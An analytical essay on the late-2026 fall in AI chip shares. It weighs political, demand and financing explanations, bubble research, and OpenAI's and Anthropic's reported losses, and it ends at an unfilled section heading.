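Customers were still buying AI chips when chip shares fell. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index drops 3.6% to its lowest level* (2026) notes that the October 15 drop came days after TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, reported 41% revenue growth on AI demand. Meanwhile, holders of CoreWeave's bonds were selling them after the company's shares fell 15%. EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026) reports that Intel's shares lost 28% by late morning on October 30 and led another broad fall in chip shares.

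The largest one-day fall came on November 5, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters story, calls it the Nasdaq's deepest one-day drop since the tariff announcements of April 2025. Investors feared that the new Congress and governors would slow data center construction. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the sell-off to voters' rejection of data centers in local ballots.

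The pattern of losses supports a political explanation. Nvidia fell 9%, its rival AMD fell 17%, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.4%. These companies would lose orders if data centers were delayed, even if customers wanted as much AI as before. Amazon and Alphabet, which have large businesses besides AI, each fell 2.2%.

Politics can't account for everything that happened that day. CoreWeave fell 10% and Nebius, another neocloud, fell 15%, even though a shortage of new data centers should help companies that already own some by letting them charge more. Both had been under pressure since interest rates rose in late summer, and by November 5 each had lost at least half its value in a month. The yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years rose to a record of about $12.70 for every $100. Investors seem to have doubted that CoreWeave could finance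 its plans, whatever happened to demand.

Later in November, much of the movement concerned Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month and got the job back on November 23. Chip shares soared, then lost most of the gain the next day. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, found only two other similar sessions in three decades.

The PHLX index fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, losing a quarter of its value in two months. It hadn't lost more than 10% in each of two consecutive months since the fall of 2008. Nvidia fell 25% in November and Marvell, which designs AI networking chips, fell 26%, while Broadcom, another large AI chip company, lost less than 1%. A general loss of faith in AI should have hurt Broadcom too. But Marvell's fall shows that Nvidia's management troubles don't explain all of the losses.

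Demand became the main concern on December 4. OpenAI had ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12), roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter. This followed what Xinhua describes as a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) says the deeper concern was whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment in it. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main investors, went from a 15% gain in Tokyo to a 7% loss.

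Interest rates are an unlikely explanation for that day's fall. Bond yields dropped after a weak report on American jobs, and lower yields should have helped share prices. The report may have lowered forecasts of company profits in general, but more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling, according to the Associated Press.

Nvidia fell 7.8%, partly because of news that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. That news probably doesn't explain the whole fall in chip shares, because AMD and Broadcom each lost about 8% too (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). If investors had been worried only about Nvidia, they might have expected its competitors to gain.

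December 4 is therefore the best example so far of disappointing demand pulling down AI shares, but the evidence of weak demand is only one company's revenue over two months. OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google, in which case total demand for AI chips wouldn't have changed much. Or they may be spending less on AI, which would be much worse for the whole industry. Combined revenue at the leading AI labs would help distinguish between these two explanations.

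The PHLX index's gains earlier in the week outweighed the one-day fall, and it ended the week 1.9% higher, at 9,362.48. It was still about 36% below its June record, well past the 20% fall that investors call a bear market. The Nasdaq remained in a correction, and the S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07.

### What fund managers believe

Prices show that investors have become less willing to pay for AI shares, but not why. Bank of America's monthly survey asks fund managers for their views, so it is one of the more direct measures of investor disillusionment. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, reports the November results, from 169 investors who manage $461 billion.

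A net 12% of the fund managers surveyed were "overweight" technology shares, down from 37% in October, the largest monthly drop since June 2006. An overweight manager holds more of an asset than usual or than its share of a benchmark. As Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查* (2026) explains, the net figure is the share of managers who are overweight minus the share who are underweight. If 42% were overweight and 30% underweight, the net figure would be 12%. Many managers may have sold just enough to move from slightly overweight to neutral, so the drop from 37% to 12% doesn't mean that they sold two-thirds of their technology shares.

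Their doubts are mainly about spending and debt. In this survey, a record net 38% said companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), published by the hedge fund site HedgeCo. Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% chose the hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit, meaning loans from funds rather than banks.

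EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) reports that 34% of fund managers surveyed chose an AI bubble as the top "tail risk" (an unlikely event that would do great damage), more than chose any other risk. Managers were asked which danger worried them most, so the figure doesn't show how many believed AI was in a bubble.

A manager could be pessimistic on all these points and still reasonably believe that AI works well for the companies that use it, and that hyperscalers are building too much for those customers. The survey therefore measures investor disillusionment but doesn't show that buyer disillusionment caused it.

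The survey also gave little warning. In October, the month the slide began, the managers were heavily overweight in technology. Bank of America collected the November answers between November 6 and 12, just after the Nasdaq's worst day of the year so far, and falling prices tend to make investors gloomier.

Only 3% of the fund managers predicted a recession, and they held just 3.6% of their assets in cash, down from 3.9% in October. If AI shares fell further, managers with so little cash would have to sell other assets to buy them, which could make a fall steeper. Bank of America's strategists concluded that the euphoria over AI had ended but that investors weren't yet frightened enough to make shares a bargain. They said the best times to buy technology shares in the past came after managers had moved to a net underweight.

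## What research on past booms says about crashes

American industries whose shares more than doubled in two years and beat the market by a wide margin crashed within the next two years about half the time. Chip shares met that description during the AI boom, and by December 4, 2026 they had fallen almost far enough to count as a crash. Unlike Gartner's chart, this evidence is about prices, but it comes from only 40 episodes and doesn't explain why only some new technologies attract bubbles. Three other accounts try to explain that, and they disagree about whether a bubble requires investors to make a mistake.

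### How often a boom becomes a crash

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can reliably identify a bubble before it bursts. If people could, shares that had soared would do unusually badly afterward, and Fama argues that on average they don't. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this claim against American share prices from 1926 to 2014.

They sorted companies into 48 industries and looked for run-ups that met three conditions:

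1. The industry's shares returned at least 100% over two years.
2. They beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years.
3. They returned at least 50% over five years, so that a rebound from a slump wouldn't count.

A run-up ended in a crash if the shares then fell by 40% or more from any point within two years. Of the 40 run-ups, 21 did. An industry in an ordinary month had only a 14% chance of a crash over the next two years. The chance rises with the size of the run-up, and the pattern is similar abroad:

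| Two-year rise, both in total and relative to the market | US run-ups that crashed | Foreign run-ups that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Fama is still right about average returns. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the two years after they passed the 100% threshold, while the other 19 gained 46%:

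(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) / 40 ≈ 0%

An investor who sold every industry at the threshold would therefore have avoided the crashes but missed gains of about the same size. Selling still had some benefit, since Treasury bills returned about 10 percentage points more than holding the industries. Even the industries that later crashed rose another 30% on average after passing the threshold, and peaked about six months later. Computer hardware passed the threshold in March 1999 and gained 113% over the next 17 months before it collapsed.

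Crashes were more likely after run-ups in which prices had accelerated or become more volatile, many companies had issued new shares, newer companies' shares had risen the most, or the whole market was expensive. Sales were growing fast both in the American run-ups that crashed and in those that continued, so sales growth didn't help to tell them apart. Rapid growth in AI revenue is therefore weaker evidence against a crash than it may seem.

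The main weakness is that the 40 run-ups aren't independent. Four of the 21 crashes were parts of the 1929 crash (cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities), and another four were parts of the dot-com crash. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge this and admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The foreign sample has 107 run-ups, but many were the same booms in other countries. I trust the direction of these results much more than the difference between, say, 53% and 65%.

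### Chip shares and the 100% threshold

Strategists at Ned Davis Research applied the three conditions to AI shares in December 2025 and found that chipmakers met all of them, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). The technology sector as a whole did not meet all three. The sector's two-year lead over the S&P 500 had peaked at 69 percentage points, Barron's reported in *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News*.

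The strategists also applied the conditions to individual companies, which the original study didn't do. Sherwood News reported that 29 companies in the S&P 500 met the conditions on October 30, 2025, compared with 46 at the peak in 2000. Nvidia was the only one of the seven largest technology companies among the 29.

Chip shares then doubled in under six months. The PHLX chip index closed at a record 14,634.72 on June 22, 2026. Its highest close in the five years to November 2024 was 5,904.54, according to YCharts' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector (^SOX)*, so it can't have been higher than that in June 2024. The two-year rise was therefore at least:

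14,634.72 / 5,904.54 − 1 = 148%

Chip stocks would have failed the second condition only if the S&P 500 had risen by more than 48% over the same period. That would have put the index near 8,090, about 11% above its December 4 close, so chip stocks almost certainly met the condition. They probably didn't beat the market by 150 percentage points, so 53% is the more relevant crash rate.

By this definition, the index would have to fall to 8,781, or 60% of its record, to count as a crash. It closed at 9,362 on December 4, so a further fall of 6.2% would be enough, slightly less than it lost that day. The comparison is approximate because Greenwood and colleagues used monthly returns for a whole industry, including dividends. Like 17 of the 21 earlier crashes, this fall has already included a month with a loss of at least 20%, as chip stocks lost 20.6% in July.

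Chip stocks have already fallen most of the way to the crash threshold, so 53% is no longer a sensible estimate of the chance that they will cross it. Investors also couldn't infer from a crossing whether chip stocks would fall further. The index stood at 7,083 at the end of 2025. Someone who heard the warning and sold then would have missed a gain of 24%, even if the index had since fallen to 8,781. This illustrates Greenwood and colleagues' point that it's hard to bet against a bubble even after identifying it correctly.

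Chips also had some of the features that accompanied past crashes. At the end of 2025 the index was 20% above its July 2024 high, so nearly all of the 148% rise came in the following six months. There is also some evidence of heavy share issuance. SpaceX, which also develops AI, raised about $75 billion in June, according to Wealth Professional's *Dow tops 52,000 as chip selloff splits markets*. But Greenwood and colleagues counted how many companies in an industry issued shares, so one large sale is weak evidence.

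### Statistical tests for a bubble

Another approach is to look for "explosive" prices. A simple version of the test uses this equation, where *y* is the logarithm of the price and *e* is the effect of news:

y(this month) = ρ × y(last month) + e

If ρ equals 1, a rise this month doesn't make another rise next month more likely. If ρ is greater than 1, each rise tends to make the next one larger. With a ρ of 1.02, for example, *y* would double in about three years without any news. Researchers estimate ρ over many overlapping periods and date a possible bubble to those in which ρ is clearly above 1.

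*Is There an AI Bubble? Robust Date-Stamping for Periods of Exuberance* (2026) adapts this test to shares whose volatility changes over time, as it does for AI companies. The new test detects explosive episodes in Nvidia and Tesla shares. An older version misdated the Nvidia episode, which suggests the results depend quite a lot on the choice of test.

An explosive price also isn't necessarily a bubble, since profits can grow explosively too. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) therefore divides the price into a part that reflects the technology's real progress and a part that doesn't. Its results for the dot-com boom show why this matters, since the standard test barely detects a bubble. Applied to the inflation-adjusted Nasdaq from 1975 to 2005, the test gives a score of 2.199, just above the 2.175 threshold at the usual 5% significance level and below the 2.660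 threshold at the stricter 1% level. It also flags May 1996, almost four years before the peak.

Some investors rely on broader signs. Fortune (2026) reported on June 12, ten days before the chip record, that the investor Owen Lamont thought 2026 was "looking like 1999". Lamont's evidence included surging growth forecasts and an unusually wide gap between the best and worst shares. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said his bubble indicators were close to their 1929 and 2000 levels but hadn't reached them. These warnings were well timed for chip shares, though the Nasdaq kept setting records until October.

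Prices can take a long time to collapse after a peak. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* summarizes a 2025 study of individual shares that at least doubled in six months and later lost half their value. About three-quarters lost half within a year of the peak, and the rest took longer. That figure covers only shares that crashed, so it doesn't measure how likely a booming share is to crash.

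### Why some technologies attract bubbles

*Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, compares technologies that attracted bubbles, such as airplanes and broadcast radio, with technologies that became large businesses without a bubble, such as lasers and FM radio. Prices alone can't explain the difference. The sample covers 88 technologies over 150 years, and the book's introduction lists 58 that are suitable for the comparison.

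Research on past booms has identified four factors that help push prices too high. When a technology's future is uncertain, investors can believe very optimistic forecasts because nobody can yet prove them wrong. A compelling story leads many people to the same forecast. Those people can then buy shares in companies devoted to the technology. Inexperienced investors are also less likely to notice that the shares are overpriced.

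The online toy shop eToys had most of these features. In February 2000 its chief executive boasted of losing money on purpose to build the brand. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that the company was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. eToys was bankrupt about a year later.

Goldfarb and Kirsch score technologies from 0 to 8. Here is a rough score for AI, with up to two points for each factor:

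| Factor | Evidence for AI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows how much buyers will eventually pay, or which companies will keep the profits | 2 |
| Companies devoted to the technology | Nvidia and CoreWeave depend mainly on AI, though the hyperscalers have other large businesses | 2 |
| Inexperienced investors | Anyone can buy AI shares on a phone, but professional funds and the hyperscalers' own profits supply much of the money | 1 |
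| Compelling story | Many people expect AI to transform nearly every kind of work | 2 |

AI's total is therefore 7 out of 8. Someone else could reasonably give it 6 or 8, but a low score would be hard to justify. If Goldfarb and Kirsch are right, AI is the sort of technology that tends to attract a bubble. Their factors don't indicate when a bubble would burst or how far prices would fall.

My main doubt is that hindsight may bias the scores. A researcher who knows that radio shares crashed in 1929 may find the story about radio more compelling, and its investors more naive, than someone scoring it in 1925 would have. Goldfarb and Kirsch told Maryland Today that bubbles are episodes in which investors "drive up prices and get fooled", and nobody can be sure that investors have been fooled until later. A fairer test would score technologies before anyone knows the outcome. AI will provide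 one such case, which won't be enough to settle much.

### A boom and bust without foolish investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows how stock prices could rise and then fall even if every investor is rational. While few companies use a technology, its failure would hurt only those companies. Investors can spread their money across many industries, so they don't demand much extra return for this risk. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt the technology, a disappointment would reduce profits across the economy. Investors can no longer avoid the risk by spreading their money, so they demand a higher return, and stock prices fall.

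The share in the earlier example was priced at $125, with $5 of cash flow expected next year, 6% growth and a required return of 10%. Suppose good news about AI raises expected growth to 6.5% but also makes it likely that the whole economy will depend on AI, so investors now require a return of 11.5%. The good news then lowers the price by a fifth, to 5 / (0.115 − 0.065), or $100.

Pástor and Veronesi call this pattern a bubble, though the price never exceeds what reasonable forecasts support. They argue that people can see it afterward but can't predict it. Historians study the technologies that succeeded, but investors at the time didn't know which ones would. Pástor and Veronesi report evidence for the model from American railroads between 1830 and 1861 and from the internet between 1992 and 2005. FARFE, the foundation that gave the paper a prize in 2025, notes that electronics in the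 1960s and biotechnology in the 1980s also boomed and then declined.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026) argue in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* that the model has a serious problem. In the simpler of the model's two versions, the economy can adopt the technology only in one fixed year. In the more realistic version, it can adopt the technology whenever that makes sense. Pástor and Veronesi wrote that the two versions behave very similarly, but Gutierrez and Ready ran the original code with the original settings and found that share prices fall before adoption only in the simpler version.

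The difference comes from how suddenly investors change their minds about when adoption will happen. Suppose the simpler version runs for 30 years, with the decision in year 8, and "never" counts as year 30. If *p* is the chance of adoption:

expected adoption year = p × 8 + (1 − p) × 30

Just before year 8, a little good news could raise *p* from 10% to 90%. That would bring the expected year of adoption forward from 27.8 to 10.2, so the required return would jump and the price would drop. If the economy can instead adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings adoption forward only slightly, so higher expected profits outweigh the higher required return and the price keeps rising. Gutierrez and Ready tried 16 combinations of assumptions. They found no bubble in the realistic version and could produce one only with assumptions they consider implausible.

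They also checked the model's most distinctive prediction, that prices fall while expected profits are still rising. In the dot-com crash, profits fell along with prices. From October 2022 to December 2025, the prices and profits of companies in five large AI funds rose together, even though one survey found that about 70% of firms were already using AI.

Chip shares have fallen since their record in June 2026 while demand for AI chips kept growing, which looks more like what Pástor and Veronesi predict. But trouble with financing could produce the same pattern. And when chip shares lost 16% between October 6 and 16, 2026, the S&P 500 hardly moved, which is odd if investors had come to see AI as a risk to the whole economy. So I doubt Pástor and Veronesi's mechanism explains much of the recent fall.

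### Railways and the frenzy before wide use

Carlota Perez, a scholar of technology and economic development, places the crash in the middle of a longer process. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each of which took around half a century to spread. Investors first fund the new industries, and early profits attract more money until prices no longer reflect what the companies can earn. During this frenzy, investors pay for far more infrastructure than customers yet need. After a crash, governments change the rules, and businesses in the rest of the economy learn to use that infrastructure.

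British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new lines in 1846 alone. Buyers paid a small deposit for their shares and owed the rest in installments, so companies were still demanding money from them after prices had begun to fall. By 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value, and companies never built roughly a third of the lines that Parliament had authorized. Many of the shareholders who had paid for the railways lost money, but passengers and manufacturers benefited from a network that grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860.

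Goldfarb and Kirsch also use the railway mania as an example, and told Maryland Today that all four of their factors were present. Historians disagree about whether inexperienced investors were a factor. Campbell and Turner (2012) argue in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naïve Investor during the British Railway Mania* that railway investors were generally not naive. If so, a bubble may not need many inexperienced investors, which would make AI's lower score on that factor less reassuring.

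If the AI boom ends as the railway boom did, many investors will lose money and businesses will get cheap computing power for years afterward. The comparison is weaker for chips than for buildings and power lines. A railway embankment can last more than a century, but an AI chip may be obsolete within several years, so a long slump could waste much of what companies have spent on chips.

It's also unclear whether Perez's theory predicts an AI crash, because the forecast depends on whether AI counts as a new technological revolution, and experts can argue about that indefinitely. In a 2024 essay, *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez treated AI as part of the information revolution that began in the 1970s, not as a revolution of its own. The 2002 book had identified the dot-com boom as that revolution's frenzy. On this reading, the crash has already happened and AI belongs to the later period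 of wide use. If AI is a new revolution, the theory predicts that its frenzy and crash would come now.

Hindsight is a problem here too, because it's easier to call the crash of the 1840s the turning point when we know what came later. Britain had other railway booms in the 1830s and 1860s, and both also ended badly.

### What would count against each account

| Account | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
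|---|---|---|
| Greenwood and colleagues | Roughly even odds that chip shares fall 40% within two years of passing the threshold | Run-ups since 2014 crash no more often than ordinary industries do |
| Goldfarb and Kirsch | AI is likely to attract a bubble, with no date for the crash | Technologies that score high in advance attract bubbles no more often than the rest |
| Pástor and Veronesi | AI shares may fall as adoption spreads, even while profits grow | AI shares fall only when profit forecasts do |
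| Perez | If AI is a new revolution, a crash and then much wider use | New technologies regularly spread through the economy without a frenzy or a crash |

These predictions are mostly compatible, because they concern different things. AI could be prone to a bubble for the reasons Goldfarb and Kirsch describe, chip shares could crash within the period that Greenwood and colleagues studied, and businesses could still end up using AI everywhere, as Perez would expect. The main conflict is between Pástor and Veronesi and the two accounts in which investors get carried away. Profit forecasts during a long fall in share prices would help to settle it. If analysts keep raising their forecasts while AI shares sink, investors are demanding more compensation for risk, though possibly because of interest rates or debt. If the forecasts collapse, as dot-com profits did, investors were probably too optimistic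 about what AI companies would earn.

Of the four accounts, only Greenwood and colleagues' has a deadline. If chip stocks first passed the threshold in December 2025, when Ned Davis Research reported it, the two years end in December 2027. They may have passed it earlier, which would make the deadline earlier too.

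## What AI companies' losses show

OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic roughly breaks even, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The argument that AI labs' losses will cause a downturn therefore applies mainly to OpenAI, which probably has enough cash until about the end of 2027. A lab's losses also depend heavily on how fast it raises spending on its next model, so they are a poor measure of whether selling AI is profitable.

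### The latest figures

OpenAI is a private company, and most of what outsiders know about its finances has leaked. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) gives first-quarter figures from documents that OpenAI sent to shareholders. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects figures for the next two quarters from press reports.

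Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Its figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The operating loss for 2025 comes from a draft of the IPO filing (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The research group Epoch AI estimated the 2025 revenue from leaked company projections.

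| Lab and period | Revenue | Operating result | Cash flow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | Not reported | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | $5.7 billion | −$9.3 billion | −$3.7 billion | Leaked |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion (adjusted) | Not reported | Leaked |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | Not reported | Leaked |
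| Anthropic, 2025 | About $4.5 billion | Worse than −$8 billion | Not reported | Leaked projection (revenue), draft filing (loss) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | +$3.4 billion | Filing, unaudited |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | Not reported | Filing, unaudited |

OpenAI also forecasts that it will burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027.

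xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is harder to follow because it now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions. Shortly before the takeover, Bloomberg reported from leaked documents that xAI had a net loss of $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025. It had used $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of that year. These figures are more than a year old, and the business has changed since. According to InterCapital, SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, so it could report healthy AI revenue even if hardly anyone paid for Grok.

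### Why the same company can report several losses

OpenAI's loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion, $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion, depending on the definition. The smallest figure is the operating loss, the amount by which the costs of doing business exceeded revenue. The largest is the net loss, which also includes a $41.6 billion accounting charge related to OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. The middle figure is the net loss minus the part OpenAI assigned to other owners.

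Anthropic's figures differ even more. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses on record, but $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion this way and its shares then triple in value. The lender can now claim shares worth $3 billion, so the lab records a $2 billion loss, though no cash has left the company. If the shares fell, the lab would record a gain. Anthropic's net loss therefore came mostly from investors valuing the company more highly.

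The operating loss is more informative, and in OpenAI's case most of it comes from research. In 2025 OpenAI spent $7.5 billion on running its models for customers and other direct costs of its revenue, $19.2 billion on research and development (including training new models), $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion on administration. Without research it would still have lost about $1.7 billion. Research computing was also the largest cost at all three labs that Epoch AI examined, making up 42% of spending at Anthropic, 45% at the Chinese lab MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, which is also Chinese.

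Labs also pay their staff partly in shares. OpenAI recorded more than $2.3 billion of such pay in the first quarter of 2026, which helps explain why it burned only $3.7 billion in cash while making an operating loss of $9.3 billion. "Adjusted" results usually leave this pay out, but it's a real cost because every new share shrinks the existing owners' stake in the company. It could also become a cash cost in a downturn, since employees whose shares have lost half their value may ask for higher salaries.

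Revenue isn't fully comparable either. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model, and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Anthropic's method gives higher revenue but the same profit. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud companies, so its lead over OpenAI is probably smaller than the figures of $17 billion and $10 billion suggest.

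### From losses to a downturn

People who cite these losses as a reason to expect a downturn usually reason like this:

1. AI labs lose a lot of money.
2. Their losses grow as their sales grow.
3. They therefore depend on a continuing supply of outside money.
4. That supply will dry up, so the labs will have to cut their spending on computing power.

The labs' suppliers would notice such a cut. In 2025 OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft alone were $17.2 billion, about a third more than OpenAI's total revenue.

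OpenAI's losses are large, but Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only 3% of its revenue. That loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion. Anthropic also spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing power bought under long contracts. This extra expense could be temporary, or it could recur whenever demand exceeds what Anthropic planned for.

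OpenAI's losses have grown in dollars as its revenue has grown, but not as a share of revenue. Its operating loss was 237% of revenue in 2024 and 160% in 2025. Its adjusted loss was 150% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 109% in the third. If OpenAI's adjustment excludes stock-based pay, the comparable figure for the first quarter was about 123%, which would make the second quarter unusually bad and the third-quarter improvement less impressive.

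Between the second and third quarters, OpenAI's revenue rose by 49% and its adjusted costs by 24%. If both rates continued, the company would roughly break even within a year. But revenue growth may slow. OpenAI told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion in annualized revenue. If revenue stayed at that level, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, and another 24% rise in costs would widen its loss to about $13.5 billion.

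OpenAI needs outside money. It had over $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026. If it burns cash as it forecast, it will have about $52 billion left at the end of the year and will run out in late November 2027. The $10 billion that SoftBank sent in October 2026 would make the cash last until early 2028. OpenAI would presumably try to raise more well before then. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

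Anthropic doesn't currently need outside money to cover its running costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But its long-term computing contracts are based on much higher sales, and five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It could need outside money again if growth stalled.

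The prediction that funding will dry up has not come true so far. In November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The sale came two weeks after the Nasdaq's worst day of the year. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

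Still, investors who will pay for shares in Anthropic may not want to cover OpenAI's losses. Global AI funding fell by more than half between the first and third quarters of 2026, by Minevich's figures. Landymore adds that OpenAI's annualized revenue in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before, which gives them less reason to trust its forecasts. Anthropic's sale raised less than the $100 billion that Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, had said people expected. Investors seem to have become choosier, which is a problem for the weaker labs, but they are far from refusing to fund AI altogether.

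### How profitable models can add up to a loss

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that a lab can lose more every year even if each of its models makes money. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes Amodei's example from a conversation with Stripe co-founder John Collison. A lab trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. Meanwhile, the lab trains its next model, which costs ten times as much as the first. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of running the models.

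| Year | Earned by the previous model | Spent on training the next one | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

Every model returns twice its cost, but the company's loss grows about tenfold a year because it pays for a much larger model before that model has earned anything. In general, if each model earns *r* times its training cost in the following year, and each training budget is *g* times the last one, then:

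company's result = (*r* − *g*) × cost of the previous model

With *r* at 2 and *g* at 10, the company loses eight times what its previous model cost. It would break even if training budgets only doubled each year. Real budgets may be growing more slowly than in the example. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power, including the power that runs models for customers, grows about fourfold a year. With *g* at 4, the company in the example would lose a dollar for each dollar of revenue.

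Amodei chose the numbers to illustrate the reasoning, and had an obvious interest in presenting labs' losses favorably. OpenAI's accounts allow a crude check of *r*. The company spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024. In 2025 its revenue minus the direct costs of earning it came to $5.6 billion, so it got back about 71 cents per dollar of the previous year's research.

In 2026, OpenAI will earn about $13.6 billion before research and overheads if its fourth-quarter revenue comes to $12.5 billion and its first-quarter margin of 39% holds all year. That is again 71 cents for each dollar it spent on research in 2025. Some of that research will bring in money in later years, which this comparison leaves out, but it also leaves out the cost of sales and marketing.

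Anthropic does far better on the same check. According to Epoch AI, it spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If running the models cost half of that, Anthropic earned back about four times what it spent on training. Its total 2025 spending, excluding the cost of running models, was roughly $10 billion, and on the same assumption it earned back about $1.70 for each of those dollars. Amodei's example therefore seems to fit Anthropic fairly well and OpenAI badly.

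### If growth stops, or a rival catches up

Suppose the lab in the example has spent $10 billion on a model by the end of 2025. Its result for 2026 depends on how much it spends on the next model and how long customers keep paying for this one:

| What happens in 2026 | Earned by the $10 billion model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budgets keep growing tenfold | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |
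| The training budget stays the same | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |
| The budget stays the same, but a rival takes the customers after four months | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | −$3.3 billion |

If the lab stops increasing its training budget and keeps its customers, it becomes very profitable within a year. This is the strongest reason not to treat today's losses as proof that AI is a bad business. But each model costs so much more than the last that one failure can wipe out the profit from all the earlier ones. If customers leave after four months, the $10 billion model loses $3.3 billion, three times the combined profit of the two models before it.

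Four months is a realistic lifetime for an AI model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI replaced GPT-5, released in August 2025, after about four months, and that the model probably hadn't earned back its development costs by then. It adds that GPT-5 may still have been a good investment, because it attracted customers and funding, and later models could reuse the research. When a lab replaces its own model, most customers presumably move to the new one, but the loss is much more serious if they move to a competitor.

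A lab therefore can't safely stop increasing its training budget while its rivals keep increasing theirs. Dubach also questions whether a model that costs $10 billion would return twice its cost if free alternatives matched it six months later.

However, all the labs might have to slow down together. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the total that their growth will depend on how many chips the industry can make. That could improve the labs' results, since none would fall behind by spending less than planned. It would be bad for chipmakers' shares, because investors have priced in years of further growth. The labs could then stop losing money as the market fell, which is the opposite of what the downturn argument predicts.

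### Do falling prices help or hurt?

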